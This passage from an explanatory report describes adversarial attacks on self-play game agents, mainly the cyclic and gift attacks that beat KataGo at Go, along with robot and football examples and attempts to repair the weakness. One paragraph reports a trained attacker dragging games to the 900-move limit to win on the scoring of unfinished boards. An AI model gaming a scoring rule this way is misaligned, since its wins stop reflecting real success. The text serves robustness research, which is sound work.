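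The wrestlers also stayed up longer than an agent that had learned to walk alone when the researchers applied a simulated wind, which the wrestlers had never encountered. In the weakest wind, a wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for the walking agent. In the strongest wind, the figures were 123 and 95. Part of the gap may reflect the walking agent's lack of practice at holding its ground. Wind also does not adapt to an agent's weaknesses as an opponent can, and other researchers later trained adversarial policies that beat agents from this project.

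### Programs that fight in shared memory

Recent work applies the same idea to programs written by language models. According to Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) was the first to propose using such models to create competing policies. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar and colleagues applied the approach to Core War, a 1984 programming game in which two or more programs, called warriors, share the same memory and compete to crash one another. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' code, copy itself or search the memory for opponents.

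Each run starts with one warrior. In every round, a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, repeatedly rewrites warriors to find one that does well against all the previous winners at once. The search keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, defined by how much memory it uses and how many parallel processes it starts. Without this rule the search found weaker warriors, so preserving variety helped even within a single round.

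The researchers first tried a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied with 96% of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 28%.

Running more rounds produced better all-round warriors, when tested against 317 human-written programs that the search had not used as opponents. Across 96 runs, there were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles of three warriors when each new warrior faced up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest. The runs also showed a weak trend towards similar behaviour, although the code remained different.

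One of the stronger warriors beat or tied with 84.5% of the human programs but lost to the other 49 of the 317, although nobody had written those programs to beat it. Average performance had improved, but existing programs could still defeat the warrior. Each run also ended without a further round to search for a program that could beat its final winner.

An autocurriculum can also use a model to choose the tasks. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses a model that analyses video of agents playing cooperative StarCraft battles and selects what they should practise next. This worked better than choosing tasks by the agents' learning signal, which can miss a policy that is close to discovering a winning strategy. The approach might help with attacks that earn no reward until they are complete, but the study did not train attackers.

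### Capture the Flag

People looked for weaknesses in the agents that Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind trained for *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. The agents played a version of Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to take each other's flag and bring it back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their base.

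Thirty agents trained at the same time. Each game used a new random map, and a matchmaking program picked teammates and opponents of similar skill from the population. Weaker agents periodically copied stronger ones, with small random changes to their settings and to how much reward they received for events such as picking up a flag. Copying spreads good play but can also make a population less diverse, and Jaderberg and colleagues list maintaining diversity as a remaining difficulty.

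The researchers used software to sort two-second stretches of play into 32 kinds of behaviour and track how often each one occurred. Agents learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training they often followed a teammate, but later they mostly stopped, and towards the end they defended their own base more. This record is more systematic than watching videos, but it covers only situations that came up in play.

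In a tournament with 40 people experienced in similar games, teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans, on maps new to both sides. No all-human team beat a team of two agents.

Jaderberg and colleagues then asked two professional games testers to find a way to beat a fixed pair of agents. The testers could talk to each other, and they played repeatedly on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. They mapped the routes the agents preferred and coordinated their attacks to avoid them. After six hours of practice, they won consistently.

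When the map changed every game, as it had in training, the testers found no strategy that kept winning. After twelve hours of practice, they won only 25% of these games and drew 6%. Random maps made the agents' habits much harder to exploit, but the testers' success on the fixed map showed that the agents did not change those habits when an opponent had learned them.

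## Adversarial attacks on agents trained by self-play

Researchers have trained attackers against frozen self-play agents in simulated robot games and in Go, giving the attackers no powers beyond those of an ordinary player.

### Simulated robots that win lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked the humanoids and ants that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. Each victim had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the victim and trained an attacker from scratch for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker was rewarded for winning and penalized for losing or drawing. It could see how the victim acted but had no access to the victim's network.

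In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while an adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers gave the runner a false view in which the blocker always appeared to be in a typical starting position. They changed nothing else about either player.

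| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner with the false view |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

Hiding the opponent from the runner made it do worse against an ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the attacker. The attacker did not physically stop the runner, so the runner must have lost because of what it observed.

The attacker's behaviour was also unlike anything in the runner's training, but unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp each won less than 1% of games against the runner. In a penalty shoot-out, though, these untrained opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so the victims there were already weak against opponents that behaved unusually.

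The attack was less reliable in wrestling, where a player who falls loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The attackers trained against two other victims won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. Gleave and colleagues also changed a rule in the attacker's favour by counting a fall before any contact as a loss instead of a draw.

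Attacks on the four-legged ants mostly failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to confuse when the attacker controls more of the numbers they observe. A humanoid opponent's joints supply 24 of those numbers, compared with 15 for an ant's. But ants are also harder to topple, so comparing these two bodies cannot show how much each difference contributed to the failures.

The researchers then trained the runner further against its attacker, whose win rate dropped to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the attacker lost its skill against an ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this, although the ordinary blocker still won about 10 percentage points more often than it had before the retraining. New attackers trained against the two retrained runners won at least as often as the first attacker had. They lay in the runner's way and tripped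 it, so the retraining had apparently removed the original confusion but left a different weakness.

### The rules of Go and KataGo's search

These victims were far from superhuman, and a humanoid that can barely balance may be unusually easy to disrupt. KataGo, an open-source Go program first published in 2019, was a much harder target.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Players may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Under the rules Wang and colleagues used, each player scores a point for every stone of theirs on the board and for every empty point in areas that only their stones border. White gets 6.5 extra points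 for moving second.

KataGo's neural network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, the program searches ahead, adding one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. The number of positions it examines is its number of visits. At each of its own turns in the tree, it follows the move with the highest score:

score = V + α p √n / (1 + m).

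V is the average estimated result of the positions already examined after that move, p is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of positions examined after the current one, and m is the number of those that follow the move. The constant α sets how much the search explores.

Suppose α = 1 and n = 100. Move A has V = 0.6, p = 0.5 and m = 60, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/61 = 0.68. Move B has a lower V of 0.5 and a lower p of 0.3, but the search has examined it only 9 times, so m = 9. It scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.8, so the search examines B next. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

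The search chooses the opponent's moves by the same rule, from the opponent's side, so it models the opponent as playing moves that KataGo's own network rates highly. If the network misevaluates a kind of position, the search can correct the error by looking far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates accurately.

### Victim-play and a search that models the victim

Wang and colleagues call their training method victim-play. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, because it is being trained to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access.

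The attacker started from random weights, and its network had 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40. The chess attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained had lost every game and learned nothing. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues started their attacker against early versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. They also used KataGo's additional training targets, such as predicting who will own each point at the end of the game, so that the network could learn something even from lost games.

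The attacker trained against KataGo also uses a modified search. An ordinary search rejects a trap that a good reply would defeat, even if the victim would almost never play that reply. The modified search instead samples the victim's moves from the probabilities given by the victim's own network. A trap that KataGo's network overlooks nine times out of ten therefore scores well.

This model of KataGo is exact when KataGo plays without search but too weak when it searches. A more accurate version runs KataGo's entire search at each of the victim's turns, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues used the simpler version for training. In five games that the attacker lost from winning positions, they found that the accurate version would have avoided the decisive mistake every time, although simulating 10 visits was enough in some positions and others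 needed up to 100,000.

### Attacks that rely on the scoring rule

The first successful attacks on Go programs exploited how computers score a finished game. Human players agree on which stones are dead, meaning that the opponent could capture them, and remove those stones before counting. Most Go software counts the board as it stands. A few dead white stones inside a large black area can then prevent Black from scoring any of the empty points around them.

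Timbers and colleagues trained a Go attacker against their copy of AlphaZero. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full. AlphaZero's network predicted a certain win, so the program passed and lost on the computer's count. The network also gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly examined it until the end. In one final position, more search cut the estimated value of passing from 1.0 to 0.23, but the search had already visited passing so many times that AlphaZero still chose it. Wang and colleagues report that in a later version of the experiment, the attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits.

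Wang and colleagues' first attacker used a similar trick. It secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere that a human opponent would have regarded as dead. KataGo passed, and the attacker passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo.

A Go player could fairly object that KataGo won these games by human standards. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was set to use, which were among the most common in its training, and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. Its score predictions were also badly wrong. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. On average, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points after its last move, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

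This answers the objection that the researchers set up the game unfairly, but the weakness mattered little in practice. When KataGo used 8 visits, the attacker won 15% of games, or 88% with the more accurate search. When KataGo used 16 visits, even the more accurate search won only 8%. A hand-written rule stopped the attack completely by preventing KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory it could not lose.

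Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the program with this rule. The attacker found a weakness that does not depend on passing or on the scoring method.

### The cyclic attack

The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. An expert on the team described a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

1. White, the attacker, begins with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human player would also expect to win as Black.
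2. At move 20, White starts building a small group in one part of the board that looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it plays mostly near the edges, so Black gains control of the centre.
3. Black's stones enclose the small group and join up behind it to form a ring. From move 74, White begins to surround the ring from outside. This takes more than 100 moves, and Black often plays elsewhere.
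4. Until move 189, Black could save the ring with a simple move and go on to win by a huge margin. Someone who had played for only a few months might find it.
5. White's move 189 closes the trap. The ring now has enemy stones inside and outside and cannot gain enough liberties to escape. Play continues for another 109 moves, but Black has no chance of making up the loss.

In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

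David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network miscounts the liberties of a group of stones that forms a ring. Information about liberties passes from stone to stone through the network's layers. In a ring, it may travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same liberties again and greatly overestimates the group's safety. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so self-play gives the network little practice with them.

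The team tested part of this explanation by comparing pairs of positions. Changing one or two stones broke the ring without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently, and the change strongly affected only two or three of the 256 channels in one late layer. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgement, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice.

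The attack developed slowly over 545 million training steps. After about 220 million, the attacker was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were usually not rings, but it won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Researchers who stopped training there could have concluded that a moderate amount of search made KataGo safe. Capturing rings became the attacker's main method at around 270 million steps, and it won consistently against KataGo with search only towards the end of training.

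### How far more search helps

The table shows the final attacker's results against KataGo without the rule about passing. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly, so enough search must eventually defeat the attack. But the attacker still wins most games at 10 million visits, when each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. That result comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The attacker's lower win rates against more search may partly reflect its own limits. It had trained against no more than 131,072 visits, and it predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search.

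To separate these effects, the team's expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had played a move that gave up its last chance to win. The researchers then had KataGo search each position for longer. It chose a correct move in two positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000, so more search helped it judge these positions better.

Those games came from an earlier attacker that had faced only weak search in training. The final attacker set deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 moves in the games with less search. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. These positions were chosen to be hard,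 but a billion visits is about 100 times what programs use in typical tournaments against each other.

### Whether the victim was superhuman

Whether the attacker beat a superhuman program depends on how much KataGo searched. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional, so the attacker's perfect record against that version does not count as beating a superhuman opponent.

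Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength on a rating scale for professional players. They started from ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and used results between programs to link it to KataGo. They rated KataGo at about 2,740 without search and 4,500 with 512 visits, when the best human player was rated 3,845. They estimated that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, far below the 4,096 at which the attacker won 97.3% of games.

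The calculation assumes that a higher-rated player will usually beat a lower-rated one. This assumption fails when the attacker plays, but that matters less here because the professionals and programs used in the estimate were all trying to play good Go. The starting point is less certain, since twenty straight wins are statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83% against those professionals. Even so, KataGo's estimated lead of more than 600 points at 512 visits leaves a wide margin for error.

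### The attacker loses to amateurs

The attacker is a poor Go player. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

| Match | Usual winner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker against KataGo | Attacker | 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits |
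| Amateurs against the attacker | Amateurs | A novice's wins and the attacker's novice-level public rank |
| KataGo against amateurs | KataGo | Estimated strength well above the best professionals |

The games against humans were not quite a fair test, because the attacker planned as though its opponents would reply like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the attacker also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

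This cycle matters more than the win rate alone because it is surprising that such a weak player can beat KataGo. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players share the colours equally, the adversary's 97.3% win rate puts KataGo's exploitability at roughly 0.95 or more out of 1. Even a strong program can be that exploitable, since a perfect player can beat it whenever it makes a single losing mistake in a game.

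The amount of computation used to train the attacker supports the same conclusion. Training took about 14% of Wang and colleagues' estimate of the minimum used to train KataGo, and an earlier version won 94% of games at 4,096 visits after using 7.6%, though both are still large amounts of computation. The attacker's losses to novices rule out the possibility that the team had found a more efficient way to train a Go program, which would have been the simplest explanation if it had played well against everyone.

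An early version of KataGo with a much smaller network held up better against the final attacker than the finished program did. When far ahead, it often made defensive moves even if they gained nothing, and some of these happened to save the ring. Wang and colleagues compare this to human beginners, who defend because they cannot tell whether they need to. KataGo may have lost this accidental protection by becoming stronger on average.

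### Other Go programs and human attackers

The attacker also beat programs it had never trained against, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues expect both programs to be superhuman at the settings used. The win rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies, and even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

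People can adapt the plan to a new opponent more easily. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available there, a KataGo bot that the team had not set up. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

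Other players have since repeated the attack against several more programs, including FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is not specific to one set of network weights. An attacker could develop the method on an open program before using it against a closed one. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the attack is simple enough for an amateur to reproduce. KataGo's developers later added ring positions to its training, which protected it from the original attacker but not from new ones.

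Training one attacker to beat KataGo was a much stronger test than three years of heavy use. Many players and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Wu had known that rings could confuse Go programs, but not that an opponent could produce them reliably.

### Searching for losing positions in football

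Training an attacker usually yields one strategy at a time. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, looked for many different weaknesses at once. Their method, MADRID, searches for starting positions in which an agent does worse than another policy would. They applied it to TiZero, which plays simulated eleven-a-side football.

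*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained its agent, also called TiZero, for about 40 days without human examples. Training began with ten stages of increasing difficulty. Early stages started close to the opponents' goal and gave the opposing players less speed and stamina. In each stage, the opponent was a copy of the agent from the stage before. TiZero then played against a growing pool of its own past versions. In one phase, it faced the latest saved version in 80% of games and older ones in the rest. In another, its opponents were chosen from the whole pool according to their strength. This resembles the main agents' training in AlphaStar, but every opponent was an earlier TiZero, and none was trained specifically to exploit it.

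MADRID measures a weakness by what the researchers call regret. Write τ for TiZero, ρ for a reference policy, and v(π, σ) for the average result of policy π against σ from a particular starting position. Scoring first counts as 1, conceding first as −1 and no goal as 0. Then

estimated regret = v(ρ, τ) − v(τ, τ).

Suppose TiZero starts with the ball near goal and plays against itself. If it scores in one game out of four and the others have no goals, its average is 0.25. If a reference policy takes over the attacking team and scores in three games out of four, the average rises to 0.75, and TiZero's estimated regret is the difference, 0.5.

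The search used 51 reference policies, of which 48 were versions of TiZero saved during its training and three were simple programs that came with the game. It divided the pitch into 160 areas and, for each combination of area and reference policy, kept the starting position with the highest regret found so far. At every step, it took a saved position, moved the players and the ball slightly at random, and tested the result. Keeping a separate record for each area prevented the search from returning thousands of variations on one mistake.

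Samvelyan and colleagues found positions in which TiZero finished poorly near the opponents' goal, made offside errors or scored own goals. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes several of these weaknesses as previously unnoticed. In each case, a policy that was weaker overall did better from the same position. Where that policy was an older version of TiZero, the agent may have lost a skill even though it kept playing against its past versions.

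Like a trained attacker, MADRID gives only a lower bound. If TiZero and all 51 reference policies make the same mistake, the estimated regret is zero. Each estimate also averages only four games, so a position can score highly by luck.

MADRID can also place the players and the ball anywhere, whereas the Go attacker had to reach its winning positions through legal moves against KataGo. A bad decision in a position that MADRID sets up is a blind spot only if an opponent can produce that position in play. Attacks near goal and offside decisions come up in ordinary matches, so those weaknesses probably matter. Showing that the stranger arrangements matter would still require training an opponent that could force them.

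## Attempts to remove the weakness in Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training their program on the kind of ring that the cyclic attack captures. Tseng and colleagues later tested this defence and two of their own. They trained new attackers against each finished program, and every program lost to at least one of them.

### Three meanings of robustness

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways, since a program can do well by one standard and badly by another.

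Human robustness concerns blunders that a person would avoid. Suppose an observer who knows everything about a game can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. If that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result, the program is not human-robust. "Intentionally" excludes luck, such as when a beginner rushes to capture stones that the opponent can no longer save and the wasted moves happen to block an attack.

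Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the victim. Repeating the victim's training produces an attacker that wins half its games, so for a 50% win rate the figure cannot exceed the computation used to train the victim. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the figure, because another attack may need less computation.

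Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as the program searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly each program improved against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. All the repaired programs needed more search to beat their strongest attackers than to beat these copies.

### Seeding self-play with rings

KataGo's developers started a small share of self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board. The network played both sides, so it learned how such positions turn out without facing the attacker. The developers wrote the first positions by hand, based on the attacker's strategy, and used them in 0.08% of games. They added others as people found new kinds of ring in online games, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

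*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker, even without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that network, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. These networks had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training that included ring positions as KataGo had by May 2023. A cyclic attacker that had been trained further beat the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The researchers estimate that KataGo needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

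In February 2024, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, added positions from this attacker's games to the training. The attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

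The large-ring attacker also beat the older December network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, while the attacker trained specifically against that network won 27%. The December network therefore already had the weakness, and the earlier attacker had found only part of it. The earlier attacker nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues guess that it had settled by chance on a narrow plan that was hard to improve.

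Pelrine, the team's Go expert, got similar results when he copied the two attacks by hand against the December network. He needed more than 20 attempts to win once with the narrow plan at 512 visits, but he won on his third attempt with the large ring at 4,096 visits.

The repair had some effect. The original attacker had won 97% of games against the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, and none of the new attackers matched that rate at the same level of search. Tseng and colleagues think the added positions may have narrowed the range of rings that work.

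### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. They started from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to capture rings, so that the new one would explore more widely. The new attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Without such a rule, players could capture and recapture the same stones for ever. The attack proceeds as follows:

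1. The attacker builds a position in which one of its groups looks dead.
2. KataGo adds a stone beside one of its own, although it has no good reason to. The attacker can now capture both stones.
3. The attacker captures them. KataGo needs to take one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier position, so superko forbids it.
4. The attacker's dead group comes back to life, which costs KataGo the game.

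KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without superko. A human player would connect the stones instead.

More search protects KataGo much better against the gift attack than against the cyclic attack, and the gift attacker's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine could reproduce the gift attack when KataGo did not search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. He and his colleagues suggest that the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to favor the gift but not enough to find the reply. The attacker therefore has to balance what KataGo examines across the whole board, whereas a cyclic attacker only has to keep KataGo's search away from the ring.

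Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the gift attacker's games, which suggests that the repair did not create the weakness. The attacker won no games against the 2022 version of KataGo, even at 4 visits, probably because it was too specialised to reach such positions against other opponents. After Wu added the positions to KataGo's training, the attacker lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

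During training, the gift attacker also learned to drag games out to the 900-move limit with long fights over repeated captures. The software then scored the unfinished board, so the attacker might have won games it would have lost if play had continued. In training, 59% of its games reached the limit. Counting these games as losses cut the share to 22%, and a penalty worse than any normal loss cut it to zero.

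### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Adding positions by hand depends on people noticing each new kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the retrained victim.

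The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A self-play game provides moves from both sides, while a game against the attacker provides only the victim's moves, so about 10% of the training data came from games against the attacker. In early experiments, raising this share to 20% or more had often made the victim much weaker at ordinary Go. The finished victim was still slightly weaker than the unrepaired KataGo, which beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits each.

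At 256 visits, the victim soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained on, and the final victim could beat all the earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues then tested the final victim against three attackers it had not faced.

| Attacker | Starting point | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker in the series | Eighth attacker | – | 59% | 42% |
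| "Atari" attacker | Early version of the original attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| "Stalling" attacker | Finished original attacker | 91% | 5% | – |

All three attackers capture rings. The stalling attacker passes on its first few turns before building one. The atari attacker leaves many of its own stones in atari, the Go term for a group that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leads the victim to build a ring held together by "bamboo joints", each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These joints are normally strong because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. When the attacker threatens to split a joint, the victim connects it and fills the ring's last liberty. The attacker then captures the ring. The victim could have avoided this by capturing one of the attacker's exposed stones.

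The two separately trained attackers used 600 visits, slightly more than the victim's 512, but the extra search doesn't fully explain their wins. With only 64 visits, the atari, stalling and gift attackers won between 55% and 91% of games against victims that used 512.

The nine rounds helped the victim most when it could search deeply, since the atari and stalling attackers won very few games at 4,096 visits. It is unclear whether longer training would have helped these two attackers. Their progress had slowed, but the original attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip) before it abruptly learned to beat KataGo at high visits. The ninth attacker still won some games when the victim used 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512.

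### How the nine rounds differ from a league

The nine rounds resemble a very small league, with one main agent and one exploiter taking turns to learn. The table compares them with AlphaStar's league.

| | AlphaStar's league | Nine rounds in Go |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers learning at once | Nine exploiters | One |
| Starting point for a new attack | Main exploiters always reset to the imitation policy; league exploiters do so a quarter of the time | Always the previous attacker |
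| Defender's opponents | 35% self-play; most other games against past players, chosen by difficulty | 82% self-play; 18% against the latest attacker |
| Source of variety | Two exploiter roles and three races | Changes from one round to the next |
| Attackers' share of the computing | 75% | 95% |

Sampling past attackers would probably have made little difference, because the victim's losses came from new attacks. The victim never played past attackers again, but the games from earlier rounds stayed in its training data. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, and it probably explains why the victim kept its defences against old attacks.

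The lack of variety looks more damaging. Every attacker in the series captured a ring, and the attacks differed mainly in where the ring lay and what was inside it. The second attacker built a very large group inside the ring, while the ninth built a small diamond of stones. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all. Each attacker started from the one before, so training was unlikely to move it away from rings as long as a new variation kept winning.

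Resetting the attacker to an early version might have helped, but Tseng and colleagues tried it only twice. Both times they started from a version that did not yet capture rings. Against the December 2023 network, the attacker found the gift attack, a new kind of weakness. Against the final victim, it found another ring attack. The starting point also matters. When they started an attacker from KataGo's own network, it made no progress against KataGo in 50 million steps.

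Running several attackers at once would also have protected the series from one bad training run. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against victims that used 16 or more visits, and the sixth and eighth had trained only against victims that used 16 visits or fewer. The victim's last repair was therefore against a weak attacker. The ninth attacker could beat every earlier victim even at high visits, so Tseng and colleagues think the weak attackers had got stuck and the victims they faced were not unusually robust.

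The cause was mainly a shortage of computing power. Over the nine rounds, the attackers needed 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as many as the victim's 282. The fourth round was the most lopsided, when the repair took 8 GPU-days and the next attack took 1,195.

The experiment shows that repeatedly repairing a program against a single line of attackers isn't enough to remove the weakness. It is weaker evidence about a full league, whose exploiters start over more often and search in several directions at once.

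### A different type of network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points on the board. The other Go programs that lost to the cyclic attack also used convolutional networks, or probably did. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer should be able to recognise a ring correctly.

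Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, using a recipe close to KataGo's. They estimated its rating at 3,974 with 65,536 visits, compared with 3,877 for the highest-rated human in history. A somewhat weaker version, which ran its search in parallel to save time, won two of three games against professionals.

The loss was to Ryan Li, who played a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, and its developers corrected it by adding positions from the opening to the training. The same method failed to remove the cyclic weakness, perhaps because a ring can take many shapes and appear anywhere, whereas an opening follows a fairly fixed sequence in one corner. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the next game, and the transformer won.

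The transformer was also vulnerable to rings. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine found the transformer the easiest of the three programs to beat by hand with a cyclic attack, also at 65,536 visits.

The researchers also built a position on an 11 × 11 board that Black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, White's estimated chance fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the ring position correctly as well.

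The transformer had 16 layers, and its attacker won even on boards as small as 13 × 13. Information has less far to travel on a small board, so the transformer should have coped well there if too few layers were the problem. A much deeper network might still do better.

### What the attacks cost

A new attacker can start from an old one, so the table gives the computation used to train each attacker, in GPU-days, with and without the earlier training. The last column compares the total with the computation used to train the victim.

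| Attacker | Victim | Total cost | New training only | Total as a share of the victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic | KataGo, 2022 | 2,223 | 2,223 | 10% |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,861 | 1,697 | 6% |
| Narrow cyclic | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,476 | 1,098 | 13% |
| Large ring | KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 | 293 | 9% |
| Ninth in the series | Final victim | 7,337 | 1,005 | 26% |
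| Atari | Final victim | 1,401 | 1,237 | 5% |
| Transformer's attacker | Transformer | 2,632 | 409 | 467% |

Wang and colleagues had estimated that training the original attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The figure here is 10% because it uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The final victim's total includes the compute used to train the first eight attackers, since it could not have trained without them.

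*Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language account of the work, concludes that beating the repaired programs took more computation than beating the original KataGo. The totals support this for the attackers that beat the repaired versions of KataGo at 4,096 visits or more. The gift and atari attackers, which succeed only when the victim searches less, took less computation in total than the original attacker. The atari attacker also learned to beat the final victim at 256 visits sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unrepaired KataGo at the same setting.

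Someone who already has a cyclic attacker needs much less compute. The large-ring attacker took 293 more GPU-days of training to beat a network that had taken 41,511, which is less than 1% as much. Its win rate was still rising when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it. Repairs to KataGo therefore increase the compute a newcomer needs, but do little to stop attackers who can build on earlier work.

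The transformer defence failed the test of human robustness, but its attacker, unlike the others, used more computation in total than its victim. This was only because the transformer had comparatively little training. Even so, the attacker's further training alone used 73% as much computation as training the transformer.

### Why the weakness survives

Wu suspects that KataGo's network miscounts the liberties of a ring. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 forum post about the attack, he attributed this to the network being convolutional and having a shortage of examples. He estimated that the simple counting method is right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training does little to push the network towards a more complicated method that also works for rings. He was more than 70% confident that this was the main reason.

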